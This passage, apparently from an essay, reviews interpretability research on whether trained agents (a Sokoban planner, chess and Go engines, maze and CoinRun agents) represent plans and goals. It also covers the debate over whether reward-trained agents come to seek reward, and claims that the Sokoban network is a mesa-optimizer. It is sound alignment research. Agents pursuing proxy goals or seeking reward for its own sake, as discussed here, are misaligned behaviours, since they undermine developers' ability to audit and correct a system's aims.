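Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the agent plans square by square. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The labels come from what the agent did in the rest of the game.

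The simplest probe uses only the 32 activations that one layer has for the square. Since "never" is correct for most squares, a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which for each label is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the label "up", P is the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are correct, and R is the share of true "up" squares that the probe labels correctly. The table gives the average over the five labels for the middle layer. The baseline probes get the raw board instead of activations.

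| Prediction | Activations, one square | Raw board, one square | Activations, 3×3 squares | Raw board, 3×3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next push of a box off the square | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The one-square baseline was bound to do badly, because a single square doesn't show where the other boxes, targets and walls are. The network evidently moves that information into its activations at the square where the push will happen. Including more squares improves the baseline a lot but barely improves the probe of the activations.

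The agent doesn't seem to store its plan as an ordered list of moves. Probes that used a whole layer to predict the agent's move a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than probes of the raw board.

The decoded plan improves if the agent has time to calculate before it moves. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five "thinking steps" at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' F1 scores rose over those ticks. They also built levels with a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a point but blocks the corridor, so the agent can't finish the level. The agent solved at least half the levels without thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. In the decoded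 plans, a path grows back from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's first move changes once that path reaches the entrance.

An unfinished plan is a better explanation for the agent's mistake of sealing the long corridor than a preference for a quick point over finishing the level. With the same weights, the agent solves the level after a pause.

To test whether the agent uses the plan, the researchers added the probe's vector for a label such as "never" or "right" to one layer's activations at chosen squares. Nanda and colleagues had edited Othello-GPT's board in much the same way. In 200 hand-made levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short path and the vector for a direction of movement on the first square of the long one. In another 200 levels, they made the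 same kind of edit to a short and a long route for a box. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way.

| Edited layer | Agent takes long path | Same, random directions | Box takes long route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

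The edits to the Sokoban agent changed only its route, unlike the edits to the maze-solving mouse, which changed its destination. Whenever a Sokoban edit succeeded, the agent still put all the boxes on targets.

### Looking for the evaluation

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans only if it also evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence of such evaluation is that decoded plans change in hand-made levels. In one level, the first plan has the agent push a box into a corridor where it would cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the plan changes to a longer route. In other levels, the first plan has the agent push two boxes to the same target, and a later plan has it push one of them elsewhere.

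Something in the network must be weakening the bad plans, but Bush and colleagues didn't find an activation that scores a plan. They inferred the agent's aim from the decoded routes, which lead from boxes to targets even in levels where they left the agent off the board. They suggest that the agent evaluates a plan against the "goal" of giving a feasible route from a box to a target.

The agent doesn't always switch to a better route when one appears. While it was playing some levels, the researchers removed a wall, which opened a shorter route for a box. The plan changed to the shorter route in three of the five examples they show. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

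In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked for the evaluation more directly. They trained another agent of the same design, and their probe predicted its box pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. Their probe for each plan's value failed, and they found no mechanism that compares plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

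They also trained a probe to predict which target comes next, and of their probes this is probably the closest to one for the agent's immediate goal. Its F1 score was 0.54, and editing the activations with it changed the agent's action as intended only 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.86 and 49.3 per cent for the probe of box directions. The network may not need to represent the next target separately, because the planned route already leads to a target.

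The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with each step. The decoded plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent had no action for standing still, so training seems to have taught it to walk in circles to gain time for planning.

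### How paths grow and compete

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of the planning procedure from the network's weights. They identified 59 of its 96 channels as *path channels*. In the simplest of these, a high activation on a square means that a box, or the agent, will leave the square in a particular direction. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two moves for the same square, such as right first and down later. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent.

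The board at the start of this section illustrates the procedure. Without the walls, the box on b4 has two equally short routes to the target on d2: down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets start pieces of path at both ends. "Down" and "right" become active on b4. "Right" also becomes active on c2 and "down" on d3, because either of those pushes would put a box on the target.
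2. Other kernels extend each piece by a square. From the box, "down" spreads to b3 and "right" to c4. From the target, "right" spreads back to b2 and "down" to d4. The pieces now form two complete routes.
3. The routes conflict on b4, where the box can go only one way. The channels for different directions suppress one another there until one is left.

The kernels that continue a path in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn it, so paths tend to run straight until negative contributions at walls or targets stop them.

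A simplified version of the competition on b4, with activations limited to the range from 0 to 1, is

down ← down + (down − right)

right ← right + (right − down)

Suppose the activations start at 0.52 for "down" and 0.48 for "right". They become 0.56 and 0.44, then 0.68 and 0.32, then 1 and 0, and the box goes down. The real network's arithmetic is more complicated, but the effect is similar. When the researchers removed the connections between "down" and "right" in a level like this one, both routes stayed active.

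In the researchers' example of a tie between two equally good routes, the network chooses "down" because the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than the "right" channels do. The choice comes from a small difference in the network's weights, not from a judgement that the route is better.

With the walls back on b2 and c3, the "down" path runs into a wall just after b3. The network produces a negative activation there, and the kernels that extended the path now spread the negative activation back along it. "Down" weakens on b4 and "right" takes over. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this mechanism by making these negative activations positive. In one large level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Across 512 levels, the edit kept the neighbouring part of the path from weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for the short-term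 ones, which also use negative activations for other purposes.

### A preference for short routes without a measure of length

The agent usually chooses the shortest route for a box, which the penalty for each step encourages. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels don't capture the length of a route at all. Paths grow one square at a time, so the shorter one usually connects first and then suppresses the others.

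To check, they started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path because that path's activations were stronger when it reached the target. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. Each step carries a 0.1-point penalty, so six extra pushes reduce the reward by at least 0.6 points, but this penalty played no part in the competition between the paths.

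Paths also fade with distance. The agent failed on zigzag levels larger than 15×15 because its plan faded before it connected. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25×25. This suggests that it had failed on the larger levels because its paths were too weak, not because of a limit on what it was trying to do.

### Is the strength of a path an objective?

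Taufeeque and colleagues regard the path activations as the counterpart of a value function, because positive and negative activations spread along a path and determine whether the network keeps it. This may explain why the earlier probe for a value attached to each plan failed, since the activations that make up the plans also rank them.

They go further and write, "We present a mesa-optimizer". They think the agent's learned value function differs from the training reward only in benign ways, such as ignoring path length. The network builds alternative routes and eliminates some of them, but to be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense it would also need an internal objective. Path strength is a doubtful candidate. It determines which route the network chooses, but it doesn't specify what a good route would achieve, and it depends partly on which route connects first and on accidental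 differences between the weights for different directions.

Neither group has found a separate representation of the aim of filling the targets. Eight channels mainly mark where the targets are, but, like the cheese channels in the maze network, they don't show whether the agent seeks or avoids those places. The target squares are destinations because of the kernels that start paths leading into them and stop the paths there. The value head is not a better candidate for representing the aim. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels, in which case its estimate depends on the plan and doesn't guide it.

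The parts of the network that nobody understands could still contain an evaluation. The researchers couldn't label 21 of the channels, some of which matter on harder levels. They also can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why a slight change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan. Four more agents trained from different random starting points also developed path channels and kernels that extend them, so the main mechanisms don't seem to be an accident of one training run.

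Jenner argued that a chess network could search without representing the aim of winning anywhere. The Sokoban agent is the best-documented example of something similar. It plans how to fill the targets, but no known component represents filling them as the goal. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that, if language-model agents turn out to search internally, researchers will be able to find, audit and correct their goals. Correcting the Sokoban agent's goal would apparently mean changing the kernels that start, extend and stop paths, because researchers have found no separate goal to edit.

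## Why states are easier to find than objectives: the cases compared

In nearly every case, researchers decoded something about the game state, and they often confirmed that the network uses it. They found much less about how the network evaluates its options, and the clearest objectives are in human-written code.

| Network | What researchers decoded | Did interventions confirm its use? | Evaluation | Objective |
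|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Every square of the board | Yes | None found | None found in the activations; the weights seem to favour legal moves |
| Chess language model | The pieces and the players' skill | Yes, for both | None found | None found |
| AlphaZero | Human concepts, such as mate threats | Not tested | Value head | Winning, in the search program |
| Leela Chess Zero | The follow-up move in a winning line | Yes, in many puzzles | Value head; a tendency towards safe moves | Winning, in the search program |
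| KataGo | Ownership of the board, a trained output | No, the engine doesn't use it to choose moves | Forecasts of result and score | Winning and points, in the search program |
| Maze-solving mouse | The position of the cheese | Yes, but control was incomplete | Value estimate, used only in training | Marks for the cheese, none for the corner |
| Sokoban agent | The planned route of each box | Yes | Strength of competing paths | No separate representation of filling the targets |

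Board states may be easier to find than objectives for several reasons. Researchers have correct labels for boards but not for objectives. If a network's objective never changes, a probe has no variation to fit. Training may build an objective into the network's preferences between moves without storing it separately. Many different objectives would also lead to the same moves. These explanations can all be true, but the cases support some better than others.

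### Missing labels

A program that implements the rules of Othello can label a million boards without a mistake, but a researcher looking for an objective must first decide what the label means. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a tennis player who might aim to win a match, to win it by a certain margin or to win it within a certain time. Each extra condition creates another candidate objective, and most matches won't distinguish between them. A formula settles such questions for KataGo's search program, but nobody has one for the aims of a network.

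Bad labels make probing harder. Probes on Go networks did much better on patterns that code can detect than on terms taken from players' comments. But missing labels can't fully explain why objectives are harder to find than states, because methods that need no labels haven't found an objective either. For example, BT4's feature dictionary contained pieces, threats and two signals that track the value estimate.

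A probe can fail even with good labels, as Rajcic and Søgaard found when they probed raw weights. One difficulty is that the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. A layer of ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways that all compute the same function, but each gives the probe the weights in a different order.

### An aim that never changes

A probe can only learn from a label that varies. If a researcher labels every position from AlphaZero's self-play games "trying to win", a probe that outputs that label regardless of the activations fits perfectly, and its r² is undefined (1 − 0/0). The result would be the same whether or not the network had an internal signal for "win".

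A few exceptions don't help much. If one position in 1,000 comes from a game that a player was trying to lose, a probe that always outputs "trying to win" is right 99.9 per cent of the time without having learned to distinguish the two aims. The variance of a yes/no label is q(1 − q), where q is the share of exceptions, so here it is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 when the two aims are equally common.

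The cases fit this explanation well. Researchers found representations of the current rule set in MetaOthello, the players' skill in chess and the next sub-task in a coding model, all of which vary. In the maze networks, they found a representation of the cheese, which moves, but not of the top-right corner, which stays fixed.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* comes closest to a test with changing aims. The linear probe for an agent's current sub-goal grew more confident as the agent moved and gave more evidence of where it was going. For each sub-goal g, the researchers then trained a matrix U that changes the network's activations e at one layer:

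e ← e + U⁽ᵍ⁾e

By applying these matrices in turn, the researchers could make the network visit places in orders that never appeared in training, with a high success rate. The edits worked best near the middle of the network, although the probe could read the sub-goal all the way to the end. The researchers needed labelled sub-goals to train the matrices, which they had because they built the tasks.

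Variation alone doesn't make something easy to find. The next target in Sokoban changes during every level, but the probe for it was poor and edits based on it rarely worked. A constant aim also doesn't fully explain why objectives are hard to find. If a network used a fixed aim to score its possible moves, the scores would still differ from move to move, and a researcher could look for them. Apart from path strength in Sokoban, the cases offer little evidence of such scores.

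### Aims built into the moves

A network may have no separate aim because it doesn't need one. Suppose a network computes the score of a move m as

score(m) = w_m · a + u_m g

where a holds the activations that describe the position, g is an activation that stands for the aim, and w_m and u_m are weights. If g is 1 in every position, the last term is just the constant u_m. A second network could drop g, add the constant directly and play exactly the same moves. Training adjusts the weights to improve the output, so it has no particular reason to produce the network with g. If the aim changes from game to game, though, no constant can replace g and the network has to carry the aim in its activations.

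The same conditions that make an objective hard for a probe to detect therefore also let a network do without representing it. We can't tell from a failed probe whether the network has no such representation or the probe missed it.

AlphaZero's training seems likely to produce built-in preferences. Its policy head learns which moves the search ranked highly, and that part of the training formula doesn't require it to learn why. The best evidence for built-in preferences comes from the Sokoban agent, because researchers traced much of its planning to particular weights and found no component that represents the purpose of its paths.

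*Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks* (2020) compared networks trained in one environment to find different sets of objects. The visual representations of networks with different targets differed about as much as those of networks with the same target, which suggests that the target had little effect on them. The comparison covered only visual representations, so the targets could still have affected other parts of the networks.

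Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that animals, too, can learn to move through a structured task by tracking their progress, without a separate representation of the goal. They cite a study of mice in which brain activity tracked how far the animal had got through a task.

The weakness of this explanation is that every failed search seems to support it. Careful tracing, as in Sokoban, is much better evidence than a probe that finds nothing, but nobody has traced AlphaZero or Leela in as much detail.

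### Many rewards, the same moves

A researcher who struggles to find the objective inside a network can't determine it from the moves alone, because even perfect play is compatible with many different rewards. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies a large family of changes to a reward that never change the best action.

Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays perfectly afterwards. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Then

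Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where R is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with a potential of zero once the game is over. Add this bonus to the reward for each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The effect on Q follows from a short proof that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out in lecture slides. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

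Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This equation has the same form as the original, with R + F as the reward and Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). The bonus therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

A simple game has three states, "level", "queen up" and "over", and a discount of 0.9. From "level", the player can checkmate, which ends the game and earns 1, or take a queen, which earns nothing and leads to "queen up". From "queen up", the player can checkmate, which again earns 1, or wait, which earns nothing. If Φ is 5 for "queen up" and 0 for the other two states, the bonus for taking the queen is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the bonus for ending the game from "queen up" is 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5.

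| State and move | Original reward | Original Q | New reward | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level: give mate | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Level: take the queen | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Queen up: give mate | 1 | 1.0 | −4 | −4.0 |
| Queen up: wait | 0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −4.1 |

The new reward gives 4.5 for taking a queen and only 1 for an immediate checkmate, but the best move from "level" is still checkmate, because a player who takes the queen loses the bonus later. That loss lowers the value of being a queen up from 1 to −4, and the best move in every position stays the same.

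Carelessly designed bonuses do change behaviour. Klassen cites an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned reward for riding towards its goal but lost none for riding away, and it rode in circles. A bonus based on potential would have taken away as much reward for riding away as it gave for riding back, apart from the discount.

Ng and colleagues also showed that these changes, along with multiplying the reward by a positive number, are the only ones guaranteed to preserve the best actions without further assumptions about the environment. In a single known environment, more changes can preserve them. In the example, the original reward for taking the queen could be anything below 0.1 and the player would still prefer mate.

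Watching an agent learn might not reveal its objective either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose initial estimates of Q include the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the bonuses. For many ways of choosing actions, the two also behave identically.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. The two rewards in the table agree on the best moves even if the rules of the game change, because the proof doesn't depend on which states follow which. But "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" agree only while the cheese stays in the corner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that uncertainty about a reward is harmless if every remaining candidate gives the same result in the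 intended use. It also proves that a reward learned from behaviour in one environment can be almost arbitrary in another, wherever actions have different consequences.

### What goes into a value estimate

A value estimate is easier to read than an objective, but it combines the objective with several other things:

V(s) = Σ P(outcome | s, rules, own play, opponent's play) × worth(outcome)

Only the last factor describes an aim. Suppose a chess engine counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and gives a position a value of 0.45. It might count a draw as 0, assume a weak opponent, and forecast a 55 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of losing. Or it might count a draw as 0.5, assume a strong opponent, and forecast a 20 per cent chance of winning, a 70 per cent chance of drawing and a 10 per cent chance of losing. The value is the same either way, so it can't show whether the engine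 scores draws highly or assumes its opponent will make mistakes.

Each factor affected at least one of the cases. New rules changed the piece values that researchers estimated from AlphaZero's games. On puzzles that Leela fails, its low estimates are consistent with the moves its own policy would play. KataGo's estimates were wrong when it misjudged the safety of a ring of stones. It would have been a mistake to interpret any of these effects as a change in objective.

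### Inferring aims from imperfect play

In the cases so far, the agent has played perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer from an agent that makes mistakes. They split the agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

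Any reward is consistent with a network's moves if it is paired with a suitable planner. For example, the Leela network that plays a quiet move when a sacrifice would win might aim to win but have a planner that misses some sacrifices, or it might aim to stay safe and have a planner that makes no mistakes. It could also have no aim and a planner that plays Leela's moves regardless, or aim to lose and have a planner that always chooses the worst move for its aim.

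Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a policy doesn't reveal its objective. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. Any pair that fits the policy must contain enough information to produce it, so the pair's description can't be much shorter than the policy's. The "no aim" explanation adds little to the policy's description, so it is close to the minimum. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that is good at winning from one that is bad at losing.

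Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that any sensible account of a human being is more complicated than these strange ones. That argument may not apply to chess engines, since "AlphaZero's search program, with these weights, trying to win" is probably about as short as any description of AlphaZero's moves, but the reversed explanation would be nearly as short.

People rule out such explanations by making assumptions about what agents are like, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs some of these assumptions too. Access to a network's internals can show that a proposed planner isn't there. For KataGo, the code is enough to show whether it is. For a network, somebody still has to decide which parts count as beliefs and which as preferences. Leela's caution could be a preference for safety or a belief that sacrifices rarely work, and the same connections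 might implement either.

### Is the objective simply to win?

Some people will object that AlphaZero's objective is obvious. The rules of chess define winning, self-play rewards nothing else, and the assumption that AlphaZero is trying to win predicts its games better than any other. On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, which Rajcic and Søgaard discuss, that predictive success justifies saying that a system has a goal, and nothing further has to exist inside it.

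Winning seems to be the right description of the complete AlphaZero engine's goal, because the search program's code and the engine's behaviour agree. It is a less convincing description of the network's goal alone. Leela's network passes up wins that its own search would find, and Othello-GPT doesn't try to win, even though Othello has a clear winner. "Get the coin" seemed an equally obvious description of the CoinRun agent's goal until researchers moved the coin. An obvious goal predicts behaviour well in the situations that training covered, but we look inside a network to learn what it will do in other situations.

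### Should planners be easier to read?

A more serious objection is that the networks in these cases are mostly too simple. A system that compares plans has to rank them by something in each new situation. Stored responses can't cover situations that never came up in training, so a capable planner should need an explicit criterion, which should be easier to find than anything in a network that relies on stored responses.

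The Sokoban agent supports part of this, because researchers eventually found that path strength ranks its routes. But they had to study the weights to learn this, and path strength doesn't specify what a route is for.

That agent, however, has only one kind of task. A planner that can either fill targets or clear them can't have a single aim built into its weights, and would have to represent the current one somehow. The objection is therefore more plausible for systems that accept many different goals, such as language models that follow instructions. Even in those systems, a readable goal may not control behavior, since the robot policies encoded the name of the newly requested object but usually fetched the old one.

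### Can the goal be read from the value function?

One commenter in an online discussion of chess models suggested looking at the shape of the value function. An agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a particular square, with a discount factor of 0.9, should assign a value of 1 to positions one step away, 0.9 to positions two steps away and about 0.39 to positions ten steps away. A researcher could find the goal by following the increasing values, without using labels or guessing what the goal might be.

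This works if the values are exact and the agent follows them. In CoinRun, the highest values led to the wall at the end of the level, and the agent ran through it when it could. Chess has no single peak because a huge number of positions are certain wins. Reward shaping can also put the peak almost anywhere. Klassen notes that if Φ(s) equals the original value of each state, the new value is zero everywhere, so there is no peak, but the best moves are the same as before.

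A better version of the idea is to recover the reward by subtraction. When the result of an action is certain,

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state. For taking the queen in the three-state game, the original values give 0.9 − 0.9 × 1, or 0, and the new ones give 0.9 − 0.9 × (−4), or 4.5. Both answers are correct, although no perfect move distinguishes the two rewards. This agrees with a result from Skalse and colleagues, who prove that Q-values leave much less doubt about the reward than the best moves do.

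Errors in a real network's estimates carry over into the calculated reward. On the forgotten puzzles, Leela's average win probability is 54 percentage points higher after the correct move than before it. Someone who assumed perfect play would therefore calculate a 54-point penalty for playing the winning move, although the true midgame reward is zero. Using the moves that the network's policy favours reduces the discrepancy to 1.4 points, so the method needs a good account of how the agent plays.

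The method also recovers only the reward that the value estimate predicts. For AlphaZero, that is the training reward, which is already known. The method can't show whether the policy pursues that reward.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

The writer Gwern was the commenter who thought that reward had removed much of the board from the championship Othello network. Gwern's exchange with Alex Turner was part of a wider dispute over whether agents trained on reward end up pursuing it.

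Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If eating pizza earned reward, the agent would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that training doesn't usually produce such agents. Reward changes the weights to strengthen whatever computation led to it, and the trained network may pursue something other than reward, or nothing in particular. In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment.

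Gwern objected that systems such as tree search plainly do optimize reward, and Turner agreed. The harder disagreement is over whether the direct methods can train a network that has itself learned to seek reward. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion, Gwern argues that they can, and illustrates this with a choice between two levers.

Suppose the left lever gives a reward and the right one doesn't. A network with no input learns to choose left. If we stop training and swap the levers, it keeps choosing left forever. It has learned a habit, and Turner's description fits it. Suppose we instead train a network with memory on many swaps and give it its reward history as input. If we then freeze its weights and swap the levers again, it chooses the unrewarded lever a few times before switching to the rewarded one.

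A calculation shows why a few failures might be enough. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent. A failure on the lever that had been better is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped. If the odds of a swap started at 1 to 1,000, five failures in a row multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024, and a swap becomes slightly more likely than not. A network that behaves as if it made this calculation is responding to reward while it acts, even though the method that trained it has no model of the levers.

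But Gwern also points out that a one-line rule could replace the network by counting recent rewards and switching levers if there are too few. It would make the same choices without calculating probabilities. Watching which levers an agent pulls therefore can't show whether it has an internal procedure for maximising reward.

Turner's and Gwern's positions conflict less than they seem to, because Turner's claim fits agents trained where the source of reward never moves, and Gwern's example depends on training in which it does. The mouse that went to the corner and the agent that ran past the coin support Turner's claim, since both passed up reward they could have had. Moving the coin in a few training levels made the coin agent much more likely to go for it, as Gwern would expect.

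AlphaZero and the maze agents are unlikely to have the reward signal as an internal aim. Their networks take a board or a picture as input, not the reward, so during play they can respond only to things that accompanied reward in training. Language models are different because they are trained on text about reward before any training with reward begins. Turner has since said that this makes reward-seeking more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still does not expect it to arise spontaneously.

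### An experiment with switchable aims

The explanations make different predictions about networks that play one game with more than one aim. Othello would suit such a test, because it is still a playable game if the player with fewer discs wins. Researchers could train three networks of the same size on the same number of games:

1. The first always plays for more discs.
2. The second plays for more discs in half its games and for fewer in the other half, and its input includes the current aim.
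3. The third has the same mixture of aims, but has to infer the current one from the results of its previous games, much as Gwern's network infers which lever pays.

If lack of variation is the main obstacle, probes should find the aim in the second and third networks. The third matters because a probe on the second might only detect that network's input. Researchers would then reverse the decoded aim mid-game and check whether the network starts playing to lose discs. If its moves didn't change, the aim would be encoded without controlling play, as in the robot policies.

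To test whether training builds a constant aim into the moves, researchers could continue training the second network with the aim fixed at "more discs". If the network still played well but reversing the signal eventually stopped changing its moves, the preference would have moved into the rest of the network. Researchers could also look for a matching signal in the first network, allowing for a rotation of the activations as in MetaOthello. If reversing that signal made the first network play to lose, the network would have had a separate aim all along, and researchers would only have lacked a way to find it.

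Studying ambiguity requires another comparison. A fourth network could receive potential-based bonuses, for example for holding corners. Its best moves would be the same as the first network's, so no position could distinguish the two if both played perfectly, but an accurate value estimate would be different. A fifth network could train only on games in which the side with more discs also holds more corners, and then play positions in which that side holds fewer. A single well-chosen position might show whether it favors discs or corners.

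*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes, citing earlier work, that behaviour alone can in principle identify an agent's goal. The agent has to see its whole situation, act optimally and generalise perfectly, and the observer has to be free to design new environments for it. Othello meets the conditions on visibility and new environments, but trained networks don't act optimally or generalise perfectly, so the moves and the edits to the network's internals would have to be used to check each other.
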